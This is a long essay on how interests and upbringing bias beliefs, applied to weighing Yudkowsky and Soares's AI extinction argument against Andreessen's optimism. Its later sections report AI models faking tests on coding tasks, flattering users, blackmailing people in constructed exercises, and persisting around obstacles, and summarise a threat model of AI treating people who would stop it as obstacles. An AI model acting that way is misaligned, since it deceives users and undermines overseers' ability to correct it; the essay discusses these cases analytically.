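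A test that required people to lose confidence whenever they lacked an independent reason to think they were right would threaten nearly every belief. To trust your eyesight, you would have to show that it was reliable without using it or relying on anything you had learned by seeing. If you tried to do the same for all your senses and memories at once, you would have nothing left to argue from. Vavova contrasts two conversations over coffee. In one, a friend remarks that you might be a brain in a vat. In the other, he confesses that he tossed a coin yesterday to decide whether to put your brain in one. Both raise the possibility of error, but only the confession triggers Vavova's test, because it is evidence that you are in error.

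Vavova's test is stricter than Elga's in one respect. Setting aside the disputed question, Cohen thought Oxford and Harvard trained philosophers equally well. At least one of them must have been misleading its students about the distinction, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard. Vavova concludes that he should lose confidence. He could have kept it if he had known, for instance, that Harvard's leading philosopher was a charismatic guru and Oxford's was a bore, because Harvard's students would then have been more likely to follow their teacher blindly.

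If our reader thinks her housemates and her friend's colleagues are about equally good at judging unfamiliar questions, she is in Cohen's position and should become less sure. If she can't tell how the two groups compare, she may be in one of the "gray cases" that Yarandi (2023) describes in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*. In these cases, learning about the influence gives someone a reason to investigate further but doesn't require her to give up the belief. She might ask her friend for the best argument he knows.

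### A safety researcher and an investor

People's interests can influence their beliefs, just as their upbringing can. Worsnip's *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory* describes a billionaire who sincerely believes that income tax is theft and has sophisticated arguments for it. Worsnip thinks that when a belief fits someone's interests this neatly, it is fairly likely that those interests biased their thinking, even if they feel they are following the arguments.

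A belief can be convenient because we would like it to be true or because it is comfortable to hold. For an investor in an AI company, the belief that AI won't cause a catastrophe is convenient in both ways. If it is true, his shares and his family are safe, and while he believes it, he doesn't have to choose between his money and other people's safety. A safety researcher presumably doesn't want a catastrophe, so ordinary wishful thinking doesn't explain her fear well. But she may find it comfortable to believe that the danger is great, because then her work matters and her friends are right.

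To apply Vavova's test, the researcher sets aside her belief and all her arguments for it, and looks at what remains. Her salary alone isn't much evidence of error, because people who already fear a danger often take jobs preventing it. But suppose her notes from last year show that she rechecked the calculations in seven of eight reassuring papers and only one of eight alarming ones. She can't excuse this by saying that the reassuring papers were more likely to be wrong, since that assumes the belief in question. By her own standards, both kinds of paper deserved the same scrutiny. She therefore has good independent reason to think she overestimates the danger, and her next step is to check the seven alarming papers she skipped.

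The investor's old emails might show that he thought the danger was serious until he bought his shares, then stopped worrying within a few months without reading anything new about it. That would be a good independent reason to think the shares changed his mind. If the emails show that he was just as calm for years before the purchase, the shares can't have originally made him calm, and he may even have bought them because he was calm.

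Either of them might also find independent evidence in their own favour. If the researcher's institute pays people to attack its conclusions and the investor's company dismisses people who attack its own, her mistakes are more likely to be caught. Her colleagues' understanding of the danger wouldn't count in her favour, because only someone who already agrees with her would see it as a sign of good judgement.

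### Yudkowsky's advice

In *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008), Yudkowsky advises people who lose trust in a source that shaped their views to doubt every belief they got from it, and to be extremely suspicious if all of those beliefs still seem right. His example is people who grew up believing in the Bible and no longer think God wrote it, but still find it full of indispensable ethical wisdom.

This advice is hard to follow when you have forgotten where a belief came from. A commenter on the essay had a close friend who turned out to be a compulsive liar. The commenter remembered some of the friend's claims as facts, without remembering who had made them, and was later embarrassed by them.

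Doubting a source's claims doesn't mean believing the opposite. A computer that stops working may only need a new power cord, as Yudkowsky says in *Guardians of the Truth*, so its owner can't conclude that every part was badly chosen. Even someone who learns that her own judgement on a subject is usually wrong can't safely reverse her opinions. Egan and Elga (2005) argue in *I can't believe I'm stupid* that the only stable response is to suspend judgement. The opposite view would also be her own judgement, so she would have the same reason to reject it.

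Yudkowsky also warns against trying to learn about a technical question by psychoanalysing the people who discuss it. He writes, "If technical arguments exist, they get priority." So the researcher in the last example would do better to check the seven alarming papers than to spend time wondering why she hadn't.

### The plan that survived its reasons

Yudkowsky wrote this advice in the same year as several essays about his largest mistake. In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), he traces his early enthusiasm for technology partly to his father, who used to say that today's regulators would have banned cars to protect the saddle industry. Another influence was a book by the science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle, which he read at nine. By the late 1990s he wanted people to build superintelligence as fast as possible, by any method that might work.

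In 1997 or 1998 he noticed that nanotechnology, which here meant building machines out of individual molecules, might wipe out humanity. He even suspected that he had missed this because he was too attached to the benefits. But he didn't rethink his plans. He still thought people had to develop AI quickly, "but now, with a different reason", which was to have it before nanotechnology.

Around 2000 he began working on how to give an AI a morality, a project he called Friendly AI. At first he treated this as a contingency plan in case his earlier view of ethics was wrong, and he still intended to start programming as soon as he had the money. Because he admitted his mistake a little at a time, he could repair the arguments for his strategy after each admission. In late 2002 he concluded that his 1997 proposals would have been fatal. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he recalls looking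 back at the careful arguments he had built for continuing at full speed, which had been his plan all along.

By his own account, he spent years making conclusion-first arguments for rushing ahead. The influences he describes pushed him towards speed, so they don't explain well why he ended up opposing it, even if some AI optimists might see them as a reason to distrust his present warnings. He also stood to lose status by changing his mind, since he writes that people working on general AI lost a great deal of it if they admitted that they weren't ready to write code. His reversal is therefore some evidence that an argument persuaded him against his inclinations.

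It is much weaker evidence that the argument was right. People change their minds in both directions, and someone correcting one mistake can overcorrect into another. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* asked Yudkowsky how far such gross past failures had lowered his confidence in his current thinking, and added that he still wrote like someone who had never admitted a failure. The question was fair, because Yudkowsky describes his younger self as a far above average reasoner who knew that rationalisation was forbidden and did it anyway, so knowing the rule doesn't protect him now either.

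The account also comes from someone who had already changed his mind. He describes his old arguments as excuses partly because he now thinks they were wrong, and a person who still agreed with them might remember the same years differently.

His own advice suggests looking for ideas that survived the change. Another commenter asked how far he had backtracked, and whether he had reconsidered if building AI was the best route. In 2008 he still hoped to work out how to build a safe AI, although he has since called for a halt to AI research. He has believed throughout that superintelligence is possible and will decide humanity's future. If this belief came from the books he read as a child, it deserved as much suspicion as his hurry did. Arguments he found later may support it well enough, but his reversal doesn't show that, because he kept the belief through it.

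### The bias blind spot

Many people question their opponents' beliefs because of how those beliefs were formed, but few question their own this way. *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), by Pronin, Lin and Ross, reports three surveys in which people, on average, rated themselves less prone to various biases than the average American, their classmates in a seminar, or other travellers at an airport. In a follow-up study, people who had rated themselves better than average read how a bias could have affected those ratings, but still insisted that the ratings were accurate and objective.

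These people can't all have been right, since a group can't on average be less biased than its own average. But some of them probably were less biased than most, and a given person can't learn from the surveys whether she is one of them. Expertise doesn't reliably help. Forensic experts regard bias as a problem among other forensic experts but find much less of it in their own judgements. How strongly people show the blind spot also appears to be unrelated to their intelligence.

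Pronin (2007), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, gives two main reasons for the blind spot besides a general wish to think well of oneself. People look for their own biases by introspection, although bias mostly works unconsciously. They are also convinced that they see things as they are, so they conclude that anyone who sees them differently is biased. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, likewise trace the blind spot partly to the fact that other people's judgements sometimes differ from one's own.

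An AI optimist who examines his own mind therefore finds arguments about testing and retraining, but when he looks at a pessimist, he notices that she has a book to sell. The pessimist finds arguments about misplaced goals in her own mind and notices that the optimist owns shares. Vavova's test addresses the second of Pronin's reasons, because people applying it may not use the disputed belief to judge who is biased. To address the first, they need better evidence than introspection, such as the researcher's notes or the investor's old emails.

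Correcting the asymmetry may also mean becoming less suspicious of opponents. Psychologists have found that people can overestimate how biased others will be.

### Two attempts at fairness

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, wrote *The Psychology of AI Doom* as a Halloween letter for The Batch, a newsletter published by the education company he founded. He says people who warn of human extinction can gain attention and the chance to pose as saviours, as well as the regulatory and financial benefits that other critics allege. He also describes how someone can give a mild warning, receive praise for it, give a stronger one, and then feel obliged to stay consistent.

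Ng concedes that it is hard to guess a particular person's motives, and says he prefers to argue about what a policy would do. He also discloses that he strongly favours the AI community and open source, which means letting anyone use and modify a program. This is more candid than most such letters, but it leaves out his income, and a company that teaches people to build AI has less to gain if they come to fear it. The gradual process could also happen to an optimist, who might mock a weak warning, receive praise from other developers, and then mock better ones.

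Ng's larger mistake is a form of Bulverism. He starts by calling the dangers unrealistic, without giving reasons, and then asks why well-informed people believe in them.

In a 2026 essay, Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, a group of professors and students at Boston University, look for bad incentives on both sides. They take it as obvious that one should discount the predictions of executives who stand to gain from AI. Then they argue that writers, artists and academics, whose livelihoods AI threatens, accept weak arguments against it. They add that this doesn't refute the arguments, which they go on to examine. For instance, against the claim that using chatbots seriously damages the climate, they calculate that a year of heavy use produces about 11 kilograms of carbon dioxide, compared with 14 tonnes for everything the average American does.

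A critic can check that comparison without considering anyone's motives. The group also explains its own stake. The professors have had to redesign courses because of AI, and the students worry that people will assume they used it. Their views range from cautious optimism to extreme worry, and they wrote the essay together partly to correct one another's biases. The arguments they call weak are about present-day chatbots. They list human extinction among the dangers that deserve more attention, so an AI optimist can't cite their essay as evidence that AI risk arguments are weak.

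They also point out that the people with the most expertise often have the most to lose. An academic who criticises chatbots may know what they do to education and also want to protect her profession. Engineers at AI companies know the systems best, but they also own shares in the companies. Ignoring everyone with an interest would mean ignoring most of the people who know the subject, so a reader needs a way to give their claims less weight without rejecting them outright.

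### Writing the discount down first

Our reader can set her discounts before she knows who they will affect. For each kind of interest, she writes down the chance that it would have convinced someone regardless of the evidence. She might write 30% for an income that depends on the conclusion and 10% for a circle of friends who share it. These are guesses, but she can't have chosen them to favour her side in a particular dispute.

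Suppose she starts with even odds that AI is very dangerous. Her only evidence is that a safety researcher is convinced it is and an investor is convinced it isn't. If neither had an interest at stake, each would be as reliable as the unmanipulated reader of the pet therapy data, so either one's conviction would have a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of their view. An income discount of 30% lowers that ratio to about 2.5. If she applies the discount to both people, their opinions cancel out and she stays at 50%.

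| Discount for the researcher | Discount for the investor | Probability that AI is very dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 50% |
| 0% | 50% | 84% |
| 50% | 0% | 16% |

The last two rows show what can happen when she decides case by case. If she trusts the researcher completely and discounts the investor by 50%, she moves from 50% to 84% without learning anything about AI. If she does the reverse, she falls to 16%. In both cases she might feel she was only being realistic about human nature.

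The same rule can give different people different discounts. She could write 50% for someone whose whole fortune depends on the conclusion and 20% for someone who could easily find another job. But she can't treat a modest salary as harmless at a safety institute and corrupting at an AI company. She should also apply the rule to herself. Her own worry gets a 10% discount because of her housemates, which would take her from 90% to 83% on the figures in the pet therapy table.

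The discount applies only to judgements she has to take on trust, not to steps she has checked. If she finds out how often someone has been wrong, she should use that record instead of her guess. She may decide that 30% was too harsh, perhaps after applying it to a researcher she admires, but then she has to lower it for the investor as well.

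## One risk argument and one optimism argument assessed in full

A reader who has set her discounts in advance can test them on two real arguments with opposite conclusions. The AI risk argument is the central case of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. The AI optimism argument comes from Marc Andreessen, a billionaire who co-founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. His essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) appeared in the first months of widespread public alarm about AI. It is a historical example, since optimists have made stronger arguments since then, but he and his firm have continued to campaign for the same position.

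### The two arguments

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) goes through the book's argument, and MIRI's *The Problem* makes much the same case for the institute. It has five premises:

1. Developers grow AI systems instead of designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers automatically, and nobody can read a system's goals from the result.
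2. Training therefore gives a system goals its developers didn't intend. Evolution similarly gave people a taste for sugar, which they now satisfy with sucralose, a sweetener that contains no energy.
3. A system that can complete long, difficult tasks will pursue its goals persistently and treat people who might stop or change it as obstacles.
4. A superhuman system would win a conflict with people. We can be sure of this without knowing how, just as we can be sure that the chess program Stockfish will beat any human player.
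5. Once a system could win, developers could no longer correct their mistakes, so their methods have to work on the first try.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if anyone builds superhuman AI with anything like present methods, everyone will die. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments step in soon.

Andreessen's essay covers five supposed dangers, including unemployment and misuse by criminals. His argument about extinction, which is on a16z's website, is much shorter:

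1. AI is mathematics and code running on computers, so it isn't alive.
2. Something that isn't alive has no goals of its own.
3. AI therefore won't decide to kill people, any more than a toaster will.
4. People build, own and control AI, as they do other technologies.

He concludes that AI will not destroy the world and may save it.

### What the authors had at stake

The charge against Yudkowsky and Soares is that they settled on their conclusion long ago and have made every new kind of AI fit it. The dates partly support this. In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, Soares (2017) was already explaining to an audience at Google why it would be hard to give such systems the right goals. MIRI (2024) called superintelligence an "imminent risk of human extinction" in a briefing a year before the book came out. Yudkowsky and Soares also have an interest in the answer,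 since they help run an institute that would presumably struggle to raise money if people stopped believing in the danger.

But the dates are weaker evidence than they seem. Soares's 2017 talk discussed a system told to fill a cauldron and the problem of giving it a suspend button, so the ideas behind premises 2 and 3 are also at least eight years older than the book. Only the examples from recent AI models clearly came after the conclusion. The conclusion was also milder at first. According to a passage from the book quoted in a LessWrong *Book Review*, MIRI's original message was that shaping superintelligence "might be technically difficult". Yudkowsky didn't start with this conclusion either, since he had first wanted to build superintelligence as fast as possible.

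Andreessen is accused of calling AI safe because he makes money from it. He discloses his financial interest at the end of the essay, saying that he and his firm are "thrilled to back" as many AI engineers as they can. According to Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, he also told a podcast that he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, so he had decided that the fear was hysterical before he began writing. Most people who write opinion pieces also make up their minds before they start, including those who do so carefully.

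Showing that the money produced the belief is harder, because an investor who already thinks AI is safe and valuable will naturally invest in it. *Why AI may not save the world* was written by another investor, who is "MASSIVELY bullish on AI" but finds Andreessen's understanding of the risks "quite basic". Investors can evidently be enthusiastic about AI without dismissing the danger.

Andreessen's later conduct has been consistent. In October 2023 he followed the essay with a manifesto that opens by claiming "We are being lied to" about technology. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups, and in the same month they explained why they supported Donald Trump's campaign. Masnick and Bode's site Techdirt points out that Andreessen has sat for years on the board of Meta, which is not a start-up.

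In August 2026 his firm raised $1.1 billion to invest in chips, data centres, robotics and other hardware (Stanciuc, 2026, *a16z has raised $1.1bn to invest in the physical layer of AI*). The firm has also helped fund super PACs, political groups that can spend unlimited sums on American elections. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes super PACs backed by a16z and OpenAI that were trying to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who proposed them.

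The largest network of this kind is Leading the Future. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that it and another network, Public First, spent $50.7 million on the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York and who lost his primary. But Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs also lost in November.

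This record shows how much Andreessen's firm now stands to gain or lose from AI, but it gives little evidence of why he believes what he does. Someone who sincerely thought AI would save the world and someone who only wanted the profits would both invest in it and oppose laws that might slow it down.

### Which premises a reader can check

The book's first premise is fairly easy to support. MIRI quotes an OpenAI researcher who said in 2024 that people don't understand how neural networks work, even though OpenAI would look better if people did.

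The second premise has a weak form, that training sometimes produces behaviour the developers didn't want, and a strong form, that training will almost certainly give a superhuman system goals that are fatal to people. Readers can check only the weak form. The book's online supplement, *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, lists six kinds of case, such as a version of ChatGPT that flattered users excessively after an update and a Claude model that faked tests on coding tasks. These cases are enough to establish the weak form but not the strong one.

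Yudkowsky and Soares chose these cases, some of which had already been selected once. The most dramatic behaviour on the list came from an early version of Claude Opus 4. The supplement reports Anthropic's view that the released version behaved roughly like other companies' models. Anthropic has also run exercises in which models blackmail people. Willison (2026) quotes a member of its alignment team as saying that the point of the exercise was to have "something to describe to policymakers". Willison also quotes Anthropic's 2025 statement that it knew of no such behaviour in real use. The exercise shows what a model can do in a situation that researchers built to be alarming, so it is weak evidence about what models usually do.

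Yudkowsky and Soares also acknowledge in the supplement that nobody knows how much today's models have in common with smarter-than-human AI, and that it would be a mistake to assume lessons from one will carry over to the other. This uncertainty weakens their own six examples as well as the optimists' examples of friendly models.

Readers can partly check the third premise. When OpenAI's o1 model was given the task of breaking into a computer system and the server wasn't running, it found a way to start the server and finished the task. This kind of persistence already exists, but the shutdown experiments showed that its strength depends heavily on what people tell the model.

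The fourth and fifth premises rest almost entirely on judgement. According to a review in Lawfare, the book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Barnett and colleagues focus on the third. They argue that Microsoft is too powerful to switch off easily but too weak to take over the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage in which people can still find and correct faults. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such systems to captive dragons, which would roast their owners once fully grown, however slowly they grew. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would make them safer.

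Andreessen's argument fails at a step that anyone can examine. The chess program Stockfish isn't alive, yet it works towards winning and changes its plans when an opponent gets in the way. MIRI uses "goal" to mean this kind of persistent steering towards an outcome, with or without feelings. In that sense of the word, Andreessen's second premise is false. If a goal has to be felt, the premise may be true, but his third step doesn't follow, because a system that feels nothing could still kill people while steering towards an outcome.

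The critic Alan Jacobs noticed a related problem in his notes on Andreessen's essay. Andreessen promises every child an "infinitely compassionate" AI tutor, but later insists that AI is only code and wants nothing. If a program can behave compassionately without having feelings, its lack of feelings doesn't prevent it from behaving dangerously.

The fourth premise is roughly true of the AI that existed in 2023, but the claim that people will keep control of much stronger systems is a forecast. Andreessen supports it by citing the Pessimists Archive, a collection of past panics about new technologies. Jacobs asks where the archive records the people who correctly predicted harm. The archive is filtered evidence because it collects false alarms, so it can't show what share of all alarms were false.

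Checking the present facts won't settle the larger dispute. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the arguments about AI that guests made on a popular podcast. They compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones and found that the two sides disagreed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes, and rarely about current facts. Yann LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agree on the current state of the technology but not on how fast it will improve or whether people could recover from a failure. Their disagreement about recovery is close to the book's fifth premise.

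### The same numbers for both

Suppose two readers each think there is a 50% chance that superhuman AI built with present methods would cause a catastrophe. One reads only the book and the other only the essay. Each thinks there is an 80% chance that all the steps she can check are right and a 50% chance that the steps resting on judgement are right, which makes a 40% chance that the argument is sound. She will give its conclusion a 90% chance if the argument is sound and stay at 50% if it isn't. These figures are invented, and they are the same for both arguments so that neither is favoured.

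Both readers have also written down that when an author's income or reputation depends on the conclusion, they will halve the odds that any set of steps they haven't checked is right. That lowers the 80% to 67% and the 50% to 33%. The discount applies to all three authors. Andreessen has far more money at stake than Yudkowsky and Soares, but he would still be rich if his AI investments failed, whereas they have built their careers on warning about the danger.

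The book's reader then takes the second premise in its weak form, finds that the checkable steps hold, and treats them as certain. The essay's reader finds that the step about living things fails, but allows a 10% chance that she has misunderstood it. The table shows the probability each reader gives to her author's conclusion.

| | Before she learns of the author's interest | After she learns of it |
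|---|---|---|
| Either argument, before checking | 66% | 59% |
| The book, after checking | 70% | 63% |
| The essay, after checking | 52% | 51% |

Learning of the interest before checking either argument lowers the reader's confidence in each by 7 points. Learning of it after the check still lowers her confidence in the book's argument by about 7 points, because she couldn't check the steps most open to wishful or fearful thinking. Her confidence in the essay's argument drops by only 1 point, because she has seen that argument fail and is already almost back to the 50% she started with.

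The next table applies different discounts. A reader who also wants to penalise the book because its authors held their conclusion for so long could use the third row.

| Odds of unchecked steps multiplied by | Either argument, before checking | The book, after checking | The essay, after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | 66% | 70% | 52% |
| 1/2 | 59% | 63% | 51% |
| 1/4 | 54% | 58% | 51% |
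| 1/10 | 51% | 54% | 50% |

For the book, the choice of discount changes the reader's answer by 16 points. Her own opinion of the steps she can't check changes it by 23. With the odds halved, she ends at 54% if she first gave those steps a 20% chance of being right, and at 77% if she gave them 80%. She would therefore probably gain more from thinking about whether people could recover from an early failure than from studying the authors' careers.

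The book's advantage also depends on which optimist argument it is compared with. Instead of the toaster argument, an optimist could argue, as Barnett and colleagues do, that language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because developers found and fixed faults, and that this will continue. Readers can check the first claim, and the experiment in which better training text greatly reduced bad choices also supports it, but the second is a forecast. If we give this argument the same numbers as the book's, the optimist's conclusion also ends at 63%, and someone who read both arguments would be back at 50%.

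### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen also makes a charge about origins. He borrows a pattern from economists, named after two groups that supported Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. "Baptists" sincerely believed that alcohol was ruining society, while "bootleggers" gained from the ban because they sold alcohol illegally. In the AI debate, his Baptists are people who sincerely fear a catastrophe, and his bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from rules that keep out start-ups. He adds that anyone paid a salary or given grants to "foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger.

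He also suggests that some developers exaggerate the danger to make their work seem important, and that AI risk has become a cult. Yudkowsky and Soares would be Baptists in this scheme, and perhaps also bootleggers because of their salaries.

To his credit, Andreessen says that questioning people's motives isn't enough and that he should also consider their arguments. He grants that the Baptists may be right and still end up serving the bootleggers. The most careful version of his charge is therefore about regulation and who will benefit from it, and it gives no reason to think that AI is safe.

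The evidence for the charge is mixed. Super PACs with OpenAI's backing spent heavily to block state rules, which is odd if the leading companies wanted rules to protect them from start-ups. But a company could oppose a different law in every state and still welcome a federal licence that its smaller rivals couldn't afford. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) note that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, along with Elon Musk, now support calls to slow down, perhaps for self-serving reasons. That support fits the bootlegger story better, though Samrat X and Sharma also warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

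One of Andreessen's examples seems to be wrong. He links to a Stanford report as an example of universities paying people to attack AI. According to Jacobs, the link leads to a project by researchers who already worked at Stanford and who found many benefits in AI along with some causes for concern.

Andreessen's rule about salaries also applies to him. If a grant to study the dangers of AI makes a researcher's warnings suspect, so are the reassurances of an investor whose fund invests in AI. Andreessen advises readers to watch what the people building AI do and not what they say, and three years later his own firm was helping to pay for a campaign against AI rules. He has no grounds for asking readers to discount only his opponents, though this doesn't make him a liar.

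A reader who did so could change her estimates a lot. If she multiplied the odds of the book's unchecked steps by 1/10 and took Andreessen's on trust, she would give the book's conclusion 51% and his 66% before checking anything. After checking both arguments, she would give the book's 54% and his 52%, even though she had accepted everything he says about his opponents' motives.
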